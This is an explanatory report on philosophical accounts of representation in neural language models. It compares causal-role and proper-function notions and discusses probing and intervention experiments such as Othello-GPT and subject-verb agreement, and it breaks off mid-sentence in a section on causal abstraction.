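# Causal-role and proper-function accounts of representation in neural language models

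## What does it mean for a language model to represent something?

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers who study the internals of language models often describe what they find as representations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions two well-known cases. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and reported that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Gurnee and Tegmark reported representations of space and time in the Llama-2 models.

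Saying that a language model represents something may just describe some numbers in a machine. It may also mean that part of the machine is *about* something, and can be right or wrong about it. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1970s over what it takes for a physical state to be about anything, and many of their theories rely on one of two main notions of function. A part's causal-role function is what it contributes now to a capacity of the system that someone wants to explain. Its proper function is the effect that led some past process of selection to produce or keep parts like it. The two coincide for a heart, since pumping is both what it contributes to circulation today and why natural selection kept hearts. The parts of a language model come from an automatic training procedure, and it is much less obvious that the two notions coincide there, or that proper function applies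 at all.

### How a language model works

Language models operate on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, a task called next-token prediction. A good model of English gives "are" a higher probability than "is". To produce text, the software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

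The model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units with a numerical weight on each connection between them. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers the units compute, vary with the input. The dominant design, the transformer, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector layer by layer (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions. So the vector at "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb, can carry information about "keys", three words back. In what follows, an *internal state* is a pattern of activations considered across many inputs.

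Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a single number, the loss. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as the expected sum of the log probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. With a minus sign in front, that is the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ is the full set of weights, D is the collection of training texts, x_t is the token at position t, and x_{<t} is everything before it. Suppose a training text runs "The keys to the cabinet are". If the model gave "are" a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the probability was 0.05, it adds about 3.0. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The formula has no term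 for grammar, so a state that carries the subject's number can affect the loss only through the probabilities it helps to produce.

Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large corpus, often trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training adjusts the base model for use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the common methods: further training on chosen examples, rewards for outputs that human raters prefer, and rewards for correct answers in areas such as mathematics and code, where answers can be checked.

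A language model's training objective does not settle whether the model represents anything. Some argue that a model trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens, and so represents nothing. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The objective shapes the model but does not completely describe what the trained model does, and a base model may be trained further with other objectives. Predicting well does not show that a model represents something either, because it can do so by relying on shallow regularities. Settling the question requires examining the trained model with a clear idea of what would count as a representation.

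### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" is often just a synonym for an intermediate activation, as Harding (2023) observes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend this usage as good engineering vocabulary because it lets researchers describe and compare the encodings that networks learn. But in this sense every internal state of every network is a representation, so there is no question about whether a particular state is one.

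Cognitive scientists use the word "represent" in explanations. In a toy example from Harding, BERT, an earlier language model, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion may well be false, but it can only be true or false if some state of the model can represent, and misrepresent, a word's part of speech. It also implies that BERT would have classified the sentence as grammatical if it had represented "waltzes" as a noun. Neither claim follows just from BERT having activations at "waltzes". The rest of this report is about the explanatory sense, because only that sense commits us to such claims.

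A representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and a content, which is what the vehicle represents. On a printed page, the vehicle of the word "keys" is some ink, and its content has to do with keys. In a network, Harding takes the vehicle to be a pattern of activations across the inputs of a task. The later layers operate only on these activations, and their arithmetic would be the same whatever the content was. A researcher could therefore know every number in the vehicle and still not know what it represents, or whether it represents anything.

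The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes what makes a state a representation from why it has one content and not another, and notes that the debate has mostly focused on content. Both questions arise for language models. A researcher might be convinced that a model's state represents something but be unsure whether it represents a plural subject, a word ending in "-s", or an upcoming plural verb.

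### Why correlation is not enough

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it correlates with. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the most permissive of three conceptions of representation, on which a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. The other two also consider whether the information is usable and whether the system uses it. Baker and colleagues consider the permissive conception suitable for researchers who want to study the mathematical properties of activations without first settling what a representation is. But it soon runs into problems as an account of representation in the explanatory sense.

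Smoke correlates with fire, and the rings in a tree stump correlate with the tree's age. Philosophers call this natural meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, natural meaning leaves no room for falsity. If this smoke means fire, there was a fire. Vapour from a stage machine isn't a counterexample, because it isn't smoke. A sentence such as "Colleen currently has measles" can be false, because it means the same thing whether or not Colleen is ill. Smoke by itself also lacks a consumer, a part of some system that reads the state and acts on it. A forest ranger who sees the smoke may come to think that there is a fire, but then the ranger's thought represents fire, not the smoke itself.

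Correlation is also too weak a condition for representation. It is symmetrical, so if it were enough to make smoke represent fire, fire would also represent smoke. Any one state also correlates with many things. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture. An activation pattern that appears at "keys" correlates with the noun being plural, the final "-s", the verb form that is likely to follow, and presumably with the writer having had more than one key in mind. The correlations alone don't determine which of these is the content.

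The worst difficulty for a pure correlation theory is what Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in poor light and thinks it is a cat. If her state represents whatever causes it, its content is "a cat or a small fox", and Joan was right. Each apparent error widens the content, so it no longer counts as an error. The same problem arises for language models. Suppose a state that normally accompanies plural subjects also occurs in "The key to the cabinets" because of the plural noun nearby. Intuitively, the state misrepresents the subject as plural. But on a pure correlation theory, its content is "a plural subject, or a singular subject with a plural noun after it", so the state is correct.

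One repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. Dennis Stampe made a proposal of this sort in 1977, on which twelve tree rings mean twelve years if the weather was normal. Fodor replied that a state that only dogs cause in good light could mean *dog in good light* as easily as *dog*. For language models, it is also hard to say which sentences are normal. The correlation would be reliable in sentences with no noun between subject and verb, but the training corpus contains many sentences that do have one, and we would need a further argument to show that the simpler sentences determine the content.

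Most theories therefore require that a state carry information, and also that the system use that information and that the state be capable of error. Harding calls these three criteria Information, Use and Misrepresentation, and offers them as building blocks for a theory rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

Requiring that a model use the information it carries rules out some candidate representations. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) decomposed the activations of a small model, Pythia-70m, into thousands of candidate "features". They found more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb when altered. The extra features carry information that the model does not use for verb agreement. This is why researchers no longer rely only on probes, which are small classifiers that read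 a property from a state. They also intervene, changing the state to see what happens to the output.

The requirement that a representation can be in error is harder to test experimentally. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the incoming image and then reaches left for a cup that is on the right. The wearer's visual states carry exactly as much information about the cup as before, so measuring that information would not reveal the error. Evidence that a system uses a state is not enough either. Millière and Buckner point out that a state may carry information and cause the right outputs and still be a mere causal intermediary, with no standard by which it could be incorrect. Philosophers usually derive such a standard from what the state is *for*, so the choice between notions of function matters here.

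### The keys to the cabinet

Subject–verb agreement is a convenient test case because everyone agrees on the correct answer. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, a study of an older type of network, Linzen and colleagues (2016) used the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb, so a system that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would produce "is".

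Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, ran the test on transformers, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A model passes a pair only if it prefers both "is" after the first and "are" after the second. The fully trained Pythia-1b, a larger relative of Pythia-70m, passed 94.8% of 192 such pairs. It failed only on sentences where the intervening noun differed in number from the subject, which looks much like the slip that human writers make. Yao and colleagues also state that any mechanism for the task must at least recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the position where the verb is due, and favour the matching verb form there.

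Suppose an internal state correlates with the subject being plural, and the model then predicts "are". What would make that state represent plurality?

The question concerns a state inside the model, which Harding calls a subpersonal representation. Whether the model believes that the keys are plural, or believes anything, is a separate question. So is whether the model's sentences mean anything, which is the subject of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) and of a large literature on both sides. Settling whether the sentences have meaning would not settle whether the internal state represents something. For instance, Lederman and Mahowald hold that a model's outputs inherit their meaning from the human texts it was trained on, and this inheritance does not depend on any particular activations at "keys".

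On a causal-role account, the state represents plurality because, in the model as it now is, supplying the subject's number to the computations that favour one verb form over another is its contribution to the model's capacity for agreement. On a proper-function account, it represents plurality because training produced or kept the state for having carried the subject's number and so raised the probability of the right verb. (Whether gradient descent selects anything in the required sense is a question in its own right.)

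The causal-role and proper-function answers can differ because the first depends only on how the model is organised now, while the second depends on how it came to be organised that way. The standard illustration is Donald Davidson's Swampman, which Landau and Keren bring into the discussion of machine learning. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. The duplicate is organised exactly as the person is now but has none of the person's history. Similarly, suppose a random-number generator happened to produce the exact weights of Pythia-1b. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on the accidental model as on the trained one, so the state at "keys" would have the same causal-role function in both. But it would have no proper function in the accidental model, because that model was never trained.

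Something can also keep its proper function after losing the corresponding causal role. Secreting melatonin is still the proper function of a damaged pineal gland that can no longer do it, which is why a doctor can say that the gland is malfunctioning. On the usual causal-role view, a part cannot have the function of doing something that it has no disposition to do. Suppose that someone damages the later layers of a model so that nothing reads the plural state any more. The state has lost its causal role in agreement, but someone who assigns functions by history can still say that its function is to carry the subject's number to the verb, and that the damaged model is failing to perform that function.

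## What is a causal-role function?

The causal-role notion of function comes from Cummins (1975), who argued in *Functional Analysis* that a part's function should be defined by its place in an explanation of how a larger system works. For example, the heart's pumping explains how the circulatory system carries oxygen and waste around the body. Most philosophers who wrote about functions in the 1960s assumed that naming a part's function explains why the part is there, so that "the function of the heart is to pump blood" tells us why vertebrates have hearts. Cummins objected that we can't deduce from an animal's circulation that it has a heart, because artificial pumps also keep blood moving. He also thought that what a heart does is not among the causes of its being there.

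### Cummins's definition

Suppose a system *s* has a capacity to ψ, and someone offers an analysis *A* that explains this capacity by breaking it down into capacities of the system's parts. In slightly simplified wording, the function of a part *x* in *s* is to φ, relative to *A*, just in case:

1. *x* is capable of φ-ing in *s*, and
2. *A* appropriately and adequately accounts for the capacity to ψ, in part by appealing to *x*'s capacity to φ in *s*.

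An analysis in this sense explains a capacity in the way we explain how an assembly line can produce a car, by listing the tasks that the workers and machines can do and the order in which they do them. By contrast, we can explain why a cork rises in water by applying a general law about floating bodies, without mentioning any parts of the cork. Cummins calls the line's organisation a "program", meaning that someone could write it out as a flow chart. A worker's function on the line is whatever he does that the explanation of the line's capacity mentions. If the line makes two products, a task that is irrelevant to the first may be his function with respect to the second.

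Under the first clause, a part's function must be something it can actually do. In the second, "adequately" means that the analysis must explain how this system actually comes to have the capacity, and "appropriately" means that this style of explanation must suit the case. For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system, ψ is transporting oxygen, food and waste, and φ is pumping. Cummins thinks "the heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification only because everyone takes this analysis for granted. A part can have a function without being indispensable. For example, the left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, although the right kidney could usually do this alone.

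To apply the definition to the subject-number state, let *s* be a trained language model and ψ its capacity to give the matching verb form the higher probability. Yao and colleagues require any mechanism for agreement to store the subject's number, carry it to the verb's position, and favour the matching form. These three steps can serve as a rough *A*. The part *x* is the activation pattern at "keys", and φ is making the subject's number available to later computations. If the model works this way, the state's function relative to agreement is to make the number available. If the model gets its verbs right in some other way, the state lacks that function, however well it correlates with plural subjects. The plural features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found to have no effect on the verb also lack it. They could still have a function relative to another capacity, such as choosing between "it"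 and "them" later in the text.

An activation pattern is less obviously a part than a heart is. But Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, allows processes, behaviours and internal states such as hunger to have functions, and Cummins's definition doesn't seem to rule this out.

### Craver's mechanisms

Cummins says little about what the "program" of a system is. A flow chart with a box marked "store number" could fit many systems whose internal workings have little in common. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, tightens the account by restricting it to mechanisms, which are collections of entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. To give a part a role is to describe what it acts on, where it is, and when it acts within that organisation. Craver contrasts the circulatory system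 with a glass of gin. The volume of the gin is just the sum of smaller volumes and stays the same when the gin is stirred, whereas circulation would stop if the heart and the kidneys were swapped.

Mechanisms also come in levels, because the parts of one mechanism are often mechanisms themselves. Craver distinguishes three ways of describing what a part does. An isolated description mentions only the part, as in "the heart contracts". A contextual description gives the part's contribution to the larger mechanism one level up, as in "the heart pumps blood through the circulatory system". A constitutive description gives the components one level down, such as the muscle fibres whose contractions make up the heartbeat. Someone may know that spark plugs produce sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine, and a complete account of the plug's role would include both.

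The isolated description of the number state is that the activations at "keys" fall into one range for plural nouns and another for singular ones, which a probe can establish. A researcher would look down to describe the units and weights that produce this difference, and look up to describe how it reaches the position of "cabinet" and raises the probability of "are". Craver's demands about place and time have an equivalent in a transformer, where information moves between token positions and through the layers in order. If the number state forms only after the last layer at which attention takes information from "keys" to "cabinet", it forms too late to affect the verb, even if a probe can read number from it perfectly.

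### What the notion leaves out

Neither version depends on how the part came to be there, so the accidental copy of Pythia-1b has the same causal-role functions as the trained model. Cummins also does not require a function to help an organism survive. He says that enabling pigeons to fly would still be a function of their wings even if flying stopped being useful to them.

Cummins also sets aside what designers intend. A device may be meant to prevent accidents but be unable to prevent any, and he mentions complex computers as another case where intended and real functions are likely to differ. This makes the notion easy to apply to language models, since no engineer decided that a model should have a number state at "keys".

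Finally, the notion of a causal-role function includes no standard of correct performance. Craver points out that heart disease has mechanisms too, and the parts of those mechanisms have roles in them. Suppose a model tends to continue "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A state that carries the plurality of "cabinets" to the verb has a causal role relative to that tendency, but this does not imply that the model ought to continue the sentence that way.

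### Do functions come too cheaply?

Because the causal-role account has such weak requirements, it may attribute functions to too many things. Hearts make thumping noises, which doctors listen to when diagnosing disease. Ruth Millikan, who defends a historical account of functions, objected that biologists say hearts are for pumping but not for thumping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* pairs her objection with an example from Paul Griffiths, in which dirt lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow of liquid, but it seems odd to say the dirt has a function.

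Cummins considered a case like this himself. Each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, the sounds combine into a general circulatory noise, and the heartbeat accounts for the throbbing in it. All of this is true, so it looks like an analysis on which the heart's function is to throb audibly. His answer is that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that:

- the capacities of the parts are less sophisticated than the capacity they explain,
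- they are different in type from it, and
- the organisation of the parts is complex.

The analysis of circulatory noise meets all three criteria poorly, because it explains a noise as the sum of smaller noises. Similarly, it is correct but uninteresting to explain the heat of a chip running a language model as the sum of the heat from each arithmetic operation. The analysis of agreement meets the criteria much better, because the operations that store and move numbers inside the model are nothing like choosing a verb, and they produce the choice only because of how they fit together. Cummins admits that these are matters of degree and that there is no sharp line below which it becomes improper to talk of functions.

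Craver complains that these conditions are only symptoms of a good analysis, and that Cummins never says what "less sophisticated" or "different in type" means. Other philosophers have added requirements. Paul Sheldon Davies attributes functions only to parts of hierarchically organised systems, which rules out the heartbeat's effect of vibrating the sternum because it contributes to no larger capacity. Morrow (2022), in *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions*, considers the functions of species in ecosystems and adds a condition of counterfactual sensitivity, which concerns what would happen if things were different. Morrow argues that this solves the problem of too many functions.

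Cummins's conditions do get rid of the throbbing. But I doubt that they get rid of diagnosis, and it isn't clear that they should.

A doctor, a stethoscope and a patient together have a sophisticated capacity for diagnosis, and the heart's noises contribute to it through a fairly complex arrangement of quite different parts. Craver accepts that hearts can therefore be for making noises. He says this idea seems absurd only until we think of a suitable mechanism for the noises to contribute to, such as diagnosis or the development of hearing in a fetus.

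This raises the worry that functions depend on what the observer values. John Searle argued that if we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the function of the heart would be to make them. Weber (2026), in *Causal Role Theories*, replies that functions can be objective features of organisms if we understand their relativity to interests differently. One way to do so, given in his earlier paper on objectivity, is to treat a function as a relation between a part, an activity, a system and a "goal state", which may be any capacity of the system and need not be anyone's goal. A claim that leaves out the goal state is neither true nor false. Once the goal state is specified, the claim is true if that state depends on the part's activity, whatever anybody values. Our interests affect only which of these truths are worth knowing. Weber accepts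 that there will be a vast number of functions, most of them of no scientific interest.

This is a good answer to Searle, but it still allows a part to have many functions, which matters more for representation than for anatomy. An anatomist can accept that a heart has one function in circulation and another in diagnosis, but someone who infers what a state represents from its function may end up with a different content for each capacity. The levels of a mechanism may not narrow the choice. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues, against Craver, that if functions depend on a perspective then so do the levels, because we use functions to decide what counts as a mechanism. For neural networks, the problem also has a mathematical form, which concerns how freely a researcher may match an analysis to a network's activations.

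### Parts that fail

The first clause of Cummins's definition causes a different problem, because it implies that a heart too diseased to pump, like the damaged pineal gland, has no causal-role function that it could be failing to perform. Karen Neander objected that biologists still classify a malformed heart as a heart and take its function to be pumping, and concluded that biology needs another notion of function. Cummins and Davies accept that the diseased heart has lost its function. Davies adds that we call it malfunctioning only because we have seen similar organs work and expect this one to work too.

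Craver tries to preserve more of what biologists say. We can recognise a broken kidney as a kidney by its position, its connections to the renal vein and artery, and what it is made of. We can then say what kidneys contribute to the type of mechanism they belong to, and that this one fails to contribute it. Ron Amundson and George Lauder similarly argue that anatomists classify organs by homology, using structural similarities, without having to mention functions.

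Within a single language model, the appeal to types works fairly well. Researchers can identify the number state by its layer and by the pattern that normally separates singular from plural subjects. They can show that it usually supplies the subject's number to the verb, and treat a sentence where it doesn't as an exception. Comparing different models is harder. Two training runs may store number in different units, and reordering a layer's units along with their connections doesn't change what the model computes, so researchers have no anatomical landmark like the renal artery to help them match states across models. Homology also brings back some history, because homologous traits resemble each other through common ancestry. This is a history of descent rather than selection, but the causal-role account was supposed to need neither.

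Treating the usual case as a standard also has a problem. If a disease ruined most hearts, failing to pump would be usual, but we would hardly say those hearts were working properly. Similarly, suppose a poor model's number state follows the nearest noun more often than the subject. When the state follows "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets", it is doing what it usually does. Craver also allows us to compare a part with how the mechanism "preferably" works. That would let us call the poor model's state faulty, but the standard would come from our preference for correct English.

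*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* replies that "capable of pumping" is incomplete until we specify the conditions. A failing heart may be able to pump efficiently with medication but not without it. It therefore has a capacity that can satisfy Cummins's first clause, but it is dysfunctional because it lacks the capacity to pump efficiently under normal conditions. This difference affects the explanation of the whole system, because if the heart needs medication to pump efficiently, the circulatory system needs medication to transport things efficiently.

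Similarly, suppose that a language model's number state carries the subject's number only when no other noun comes before the verb. The limit of the state then explains why the model's capacity for agreement has the same limit. This reply has the advantage of staying within Cummins's project of explaining capacities. But it does not obviously help with a heart that no treatment could make pump, unless "treatment" includes rebuilding the heart. It also relies on a set of normal conditions that someone has to specify, and sentences with and without another noun before the verb are both very common in a language model's training text. We can use the causal-role account to identify when the state stops supplying the subject's number, but we need something more to show that the state has made a mistake, as misrepresentation requires.

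### What a representation claim amounts to

On the causal-role account, a state represents a property if it carries information about that property and doing so contributes to a stated capacity of the system.

The fact that the state carries the information must itself contribute to the capacity. For example, the pattern at "keys" might mark the word both as plural and as the subject, while later layers use only the subject mark, to find the right position, and get the number from somewhere else. The pattern would then carry information about number, but it would contribute to agreement only by marking the subject. On this notion, it would not represent number for the purposes of agreement.

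The capacity has to be stated because changing it can change the function. In a hypothetical example, one state at "keys" is involved in three capacities that a language model might have.

Relative to next-token prediction, the state's function is to help make the probabilities fit what people write, both at the verb and at later words such as "they" and "their". This includes people's mistakes. Writers sometimes put "are" after "The key to the cabinets", so a state that lets the plural "cabinets" partly influence the prediction of the verb might improve the model's predictions.

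Letting that plurality through would hinder the model in judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The verb is also already given in this task, so the state no longer helps to predict anything. Given "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", the state's function in this task is to supply the subject's number so that the model can compare it with the verb's.

Relative to answering questions about a text, such as whether there is more than one key, the state's function is to supply information about how many keys the text describes. The word "keys" is grammatically plural and refers to more than one key, but "scissors" is plural even when it refers to a single pair, as it may in "The scissors are in the drawer". A state that tracked grammatical number would help the model choose "are" but could lead it to the wrong answer about how many pairs there were. A state that tracked the number of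 objects would help the model answer that question but could lead it to choose "is".

According to Weber, a function claim is incomplete without a goal state. He suggests that biologists who agree on all the other facts sometimes disagree about a part's function because they have different goal states in mind. The claim "this state represents plurality" is incomplete in the same way. Two researchers could disagree about whether a state represents a plural noun or a number of keys if one is explaining how the model chooses verbs and the other is explaining how it answers questions.

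## How do experiments show that an internal state plays a causal role?

Language models are well suited to experiments on what information a state carries and what that information contributes to a capacity. A researcher can record every activation, change any of them while the model runs, and run the same sentence again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Harding turns the criteria of Information, Use and Misrepresentation into tests that use probes and interventions.

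### Measuring information

Let Z be a property of sentences, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and let h be the state, which varies from sentence to sentence. The information that h carries about Z is their mutual information:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

The entropy H(Z) measures how uncertain someone would be about Z before seeing the state, and H(Z|h) measures their average uncertainty after seeing it. If half of the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

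Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly for a state made of thousands of numbers, but a probe puts a limit on it. The researcher trains a probe g on some sentences, tests it on others, and records its average loss, which has the same form as a language model's but is in bits here. The expected loss has two components:

$$L(g) = H(Z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(Z \mid h)\,\|\,g(h)\big)\right]$$

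Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is at least H(Z|h), and the state carries at least H(Z) − L(g) bits of information about Z. Suppose the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, as it would be if the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.87 every time. The state then carries at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about the subject's number. A probe that always gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, so its bound is zero. A bound of zero does not show that the state carries no information, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

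A state can pass this test too easily. The text contains all the available information about the subject's number, so a probe elaborate enough to parse English could recover the number from the text alone. According to Harding, activations preserve nearly everything about the input, so an elaborate probe could recover it from them too. Researchers therefore limit what a probe can learn. In a "control task", they randomise the labels so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them, and they keep only the kinds of probe that fail. If a simple probe then succeeds on the real labels, that is better evidence that the activations encode the number in a form that later layers could use, but it doesn't show that those layers do use it.

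### Taking the information away

To test for use, Harding considers what would happen if the state lost its information about Z but otherwise stayed the same. If the output would get worse by the task's measure of success, the model was using the information on that input.

The information has to become less available to the later layers in particular. But although we know all of their arithmetic, no step in it bears the label "read the subject's number". Harding uses probes as stand-ins. Let G be the set of successful probes that read the state in a way the later layers plausibly could. If the later layers were linear, for instance, G would contain only linear probes. An intervention *a* on the activation h(s) for a sentence s meets the *ablate condition* if it makes every probe in G less certain about Z:

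$$H\big(g(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g(h(s))\big)$$

It meets the *control condition* if, for every other property Y, it leaves the predictions of the corresponding probes almost unchanged:

$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h(s))\,\|\,g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0$$

An *ablating intervention* meets both conditions.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a model is given "The keys to the cabinet". The probes assign "plural" a probability of 0.98, and the model assigns "are" a probability of 0.95. After the intervention, the probes' probability for "plural" drops to 0.5, while their predictions about other properties, such as which word is the subject, barely change. The model's probability for "are" falls to 0.55, so the loss on that token rises from −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 to −ln 0.55 ≈ 0.60 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If an equally large change in a random direction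 raises the loss only to 0.06, the model was using the information about grammatical number.

The result would be much weaker without the control condition. Harding imagines that BERT is filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly ranks "waves" above "wave". A researcher removes the information about whether each noun is singular or plural, and BERT no longer ranks "waves" higher. The researcher doesn't know that the intervention also scrambled the model's information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which may be why the ranking changed.

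No experiment can check every probe and every property. Harding suggests training several probes, controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and comparing the results with random interventions of the same size. Some of these properties, such as a final "-s", are easy to separate from plurality, because words like "children" are plural without one. An upcoming plural verb is harder to separate from a plural subject, because the two nearly always occur together in correct English. Harding accepts that if no intervention can change one property without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which one the state represents.

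Existing methods only approximate an ablating intervention. In iterative null-space projection, a researcher trains a linear probe, deletes the directions in the activations that the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until linear probes fail. A non-linear probe may still succeed, in which case the later layers might be able to find the information too. The deleted directions may also overlap with those that encode other properties, which would violate the control condition.

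Deleting a state can give misleading results even when the deletion removes nothing else. Back-up mechanisms later in the model may restore the right answer, so a state that the model normally uses to produce that answer appears to have no effect. The deletion may also push the activations so far outside their usual range that the model behaves strangely for reasons unrelated to number.

Harding's test for misrepresentation uses a *correcting intervention*, which moves the probes' predictions about Z towards its true value and leaves their predictions about other properties unchanged. If the intervention improves the output, the original state misrepresented Z on that input.

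### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind is Li and colleagues' Othello study, first released in 2022. They trained a small transformer solely to predict the next move from the preceding moves, which were written as the names of squares. The model never saw a board. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, but non-linear probes did well on the trained model and much worse on an untrained network of the same design, so the probes alone could not explain the accuracy.

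The intervention was more informative than the probes. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, then checked which moves the model predicted. The model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could reach that board. This is good evidence that the model's internal board state plays a causal role in predicting legal moves. We would not expect a model that had only memorised common sequences to respond to an impossible board in this way.

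In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes do work if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The model predicts both players' moves, and its activations record discs by owner, not colour. Using the new labels, they could change the model's predictions by adding a simple vector to its activations. The original conclusion, that the model uses information about the board, still held, but the description of the vehicle changed from non-linear to linear, and the natural description of the content changed from "black" to "mine". The earlier non-linear probes had succeeded with colour labels because such probes can compute a disc's colour from its owner and whose turn it is.

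Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a large body of research that assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts in linear structures such as directions in activation space. Their main exception is a group of small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using a clearly non-linear code. They knew of no pretrained large language model that used a non-linear representation as a causal variable.

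### Information that is there but little used

A model can contain information that it does not use. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave language models a toy world to work out from a prompt. In one version, each square of a four-by-four grid holds a different fruit. The prompt lists the fruits along a random walk of 48 to 80 steps between neighbouring squares, but does not describe the grid. It then gives examples of a move two squares to the right, such as "lime" to "fig", and the model has to complete another move of the same kind.

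Lepori and colleagues had previously found that models do badly at this task. Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 worked demonstrations before the same question. The fruits were in different places in each demonstration, so the model could not just copy an answer. Accuracy improved on all five grid layouts in all three of the Qwen3 models they studied most closely.

To find the reason, they used a probe that turned the activations for each fruit into a point in a space of two or four dimensions, then predicted which fruits were neighbours from the distances between the points. The probe worked about as well with no demonstrations as with 32, so the models had apparently built an equally good map in both cases.

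Matsutani and colleagues erased the map by removing the directions that the probe relied on. They then retrained the probe and repeated the process, in case the model could repair the damage. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions, matching the size of the change. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the correct answer more than random erasure did, and the gap was larger when the prompt included demonstrations. They describe the models' use of the map as "greater, though still partial".

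The map had also moved, so a probe trained on activations from prompts with demonstrations could not properly read it from prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations shift the map to a part of the activation space from which later computations can read it more effectively. This would explain why probes trained separately on each kind of prompt do equally well, since each can be fitted to the map's location. But this is an interpretation of several correlated changes, and they did not show that moving the map is enough to improve the answers.

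Matsutani and colleagues' control is also weaker than Harding's. Removing random directions rules out that any damage of that size would have the same effect, but they acknowledge that the erasure may also have removed something else relevant to the task. They add that the demonstrations help in other ways, for example by letting a model eliminate candidate answers.

On the causal-role account, the result means a state's function can depend on the prompt. This fits Harding's test, which is whether a model uses information to perform a task on a particular input. A researcher who only probed the Qwen3 models would overstate how much the map affects the output when the prompt has no demonstrations. Intervening only on prompts without demonstrations would also be misleading, because the map can have more effect when demonstrations are included.

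### Matching a network to an algorithm

Erasing a state can show that it matters, but not what the rest of the model does with it. To find that out, a researcher needs a hypothesis about the whole process, like the analysis *A* in Cummins's definition, and a way to test it. *Causal abstraction* is one way to test such a hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues treat both the hypothesized algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for calculating each variable from others. In a simple algorithm for subject-verb agreement, one rule calculates the subject's number, N, from the sentence, and another calculates the verb form from N.

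The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects. In symbols, for every permitted intervention i on the network L,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where H is the algorithm, ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. We can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change first and then run the algorithm. The answer has to be the same either way.

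The usual way to test this is with an *interchange intervention*, which sets a variable to the value it would have had if the input had been different. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The key to the cabinet", but replaces its state at "cabinet" with the corresponding state from another sentence. Two hypotheses about what the state holds make different predictions about the verb:

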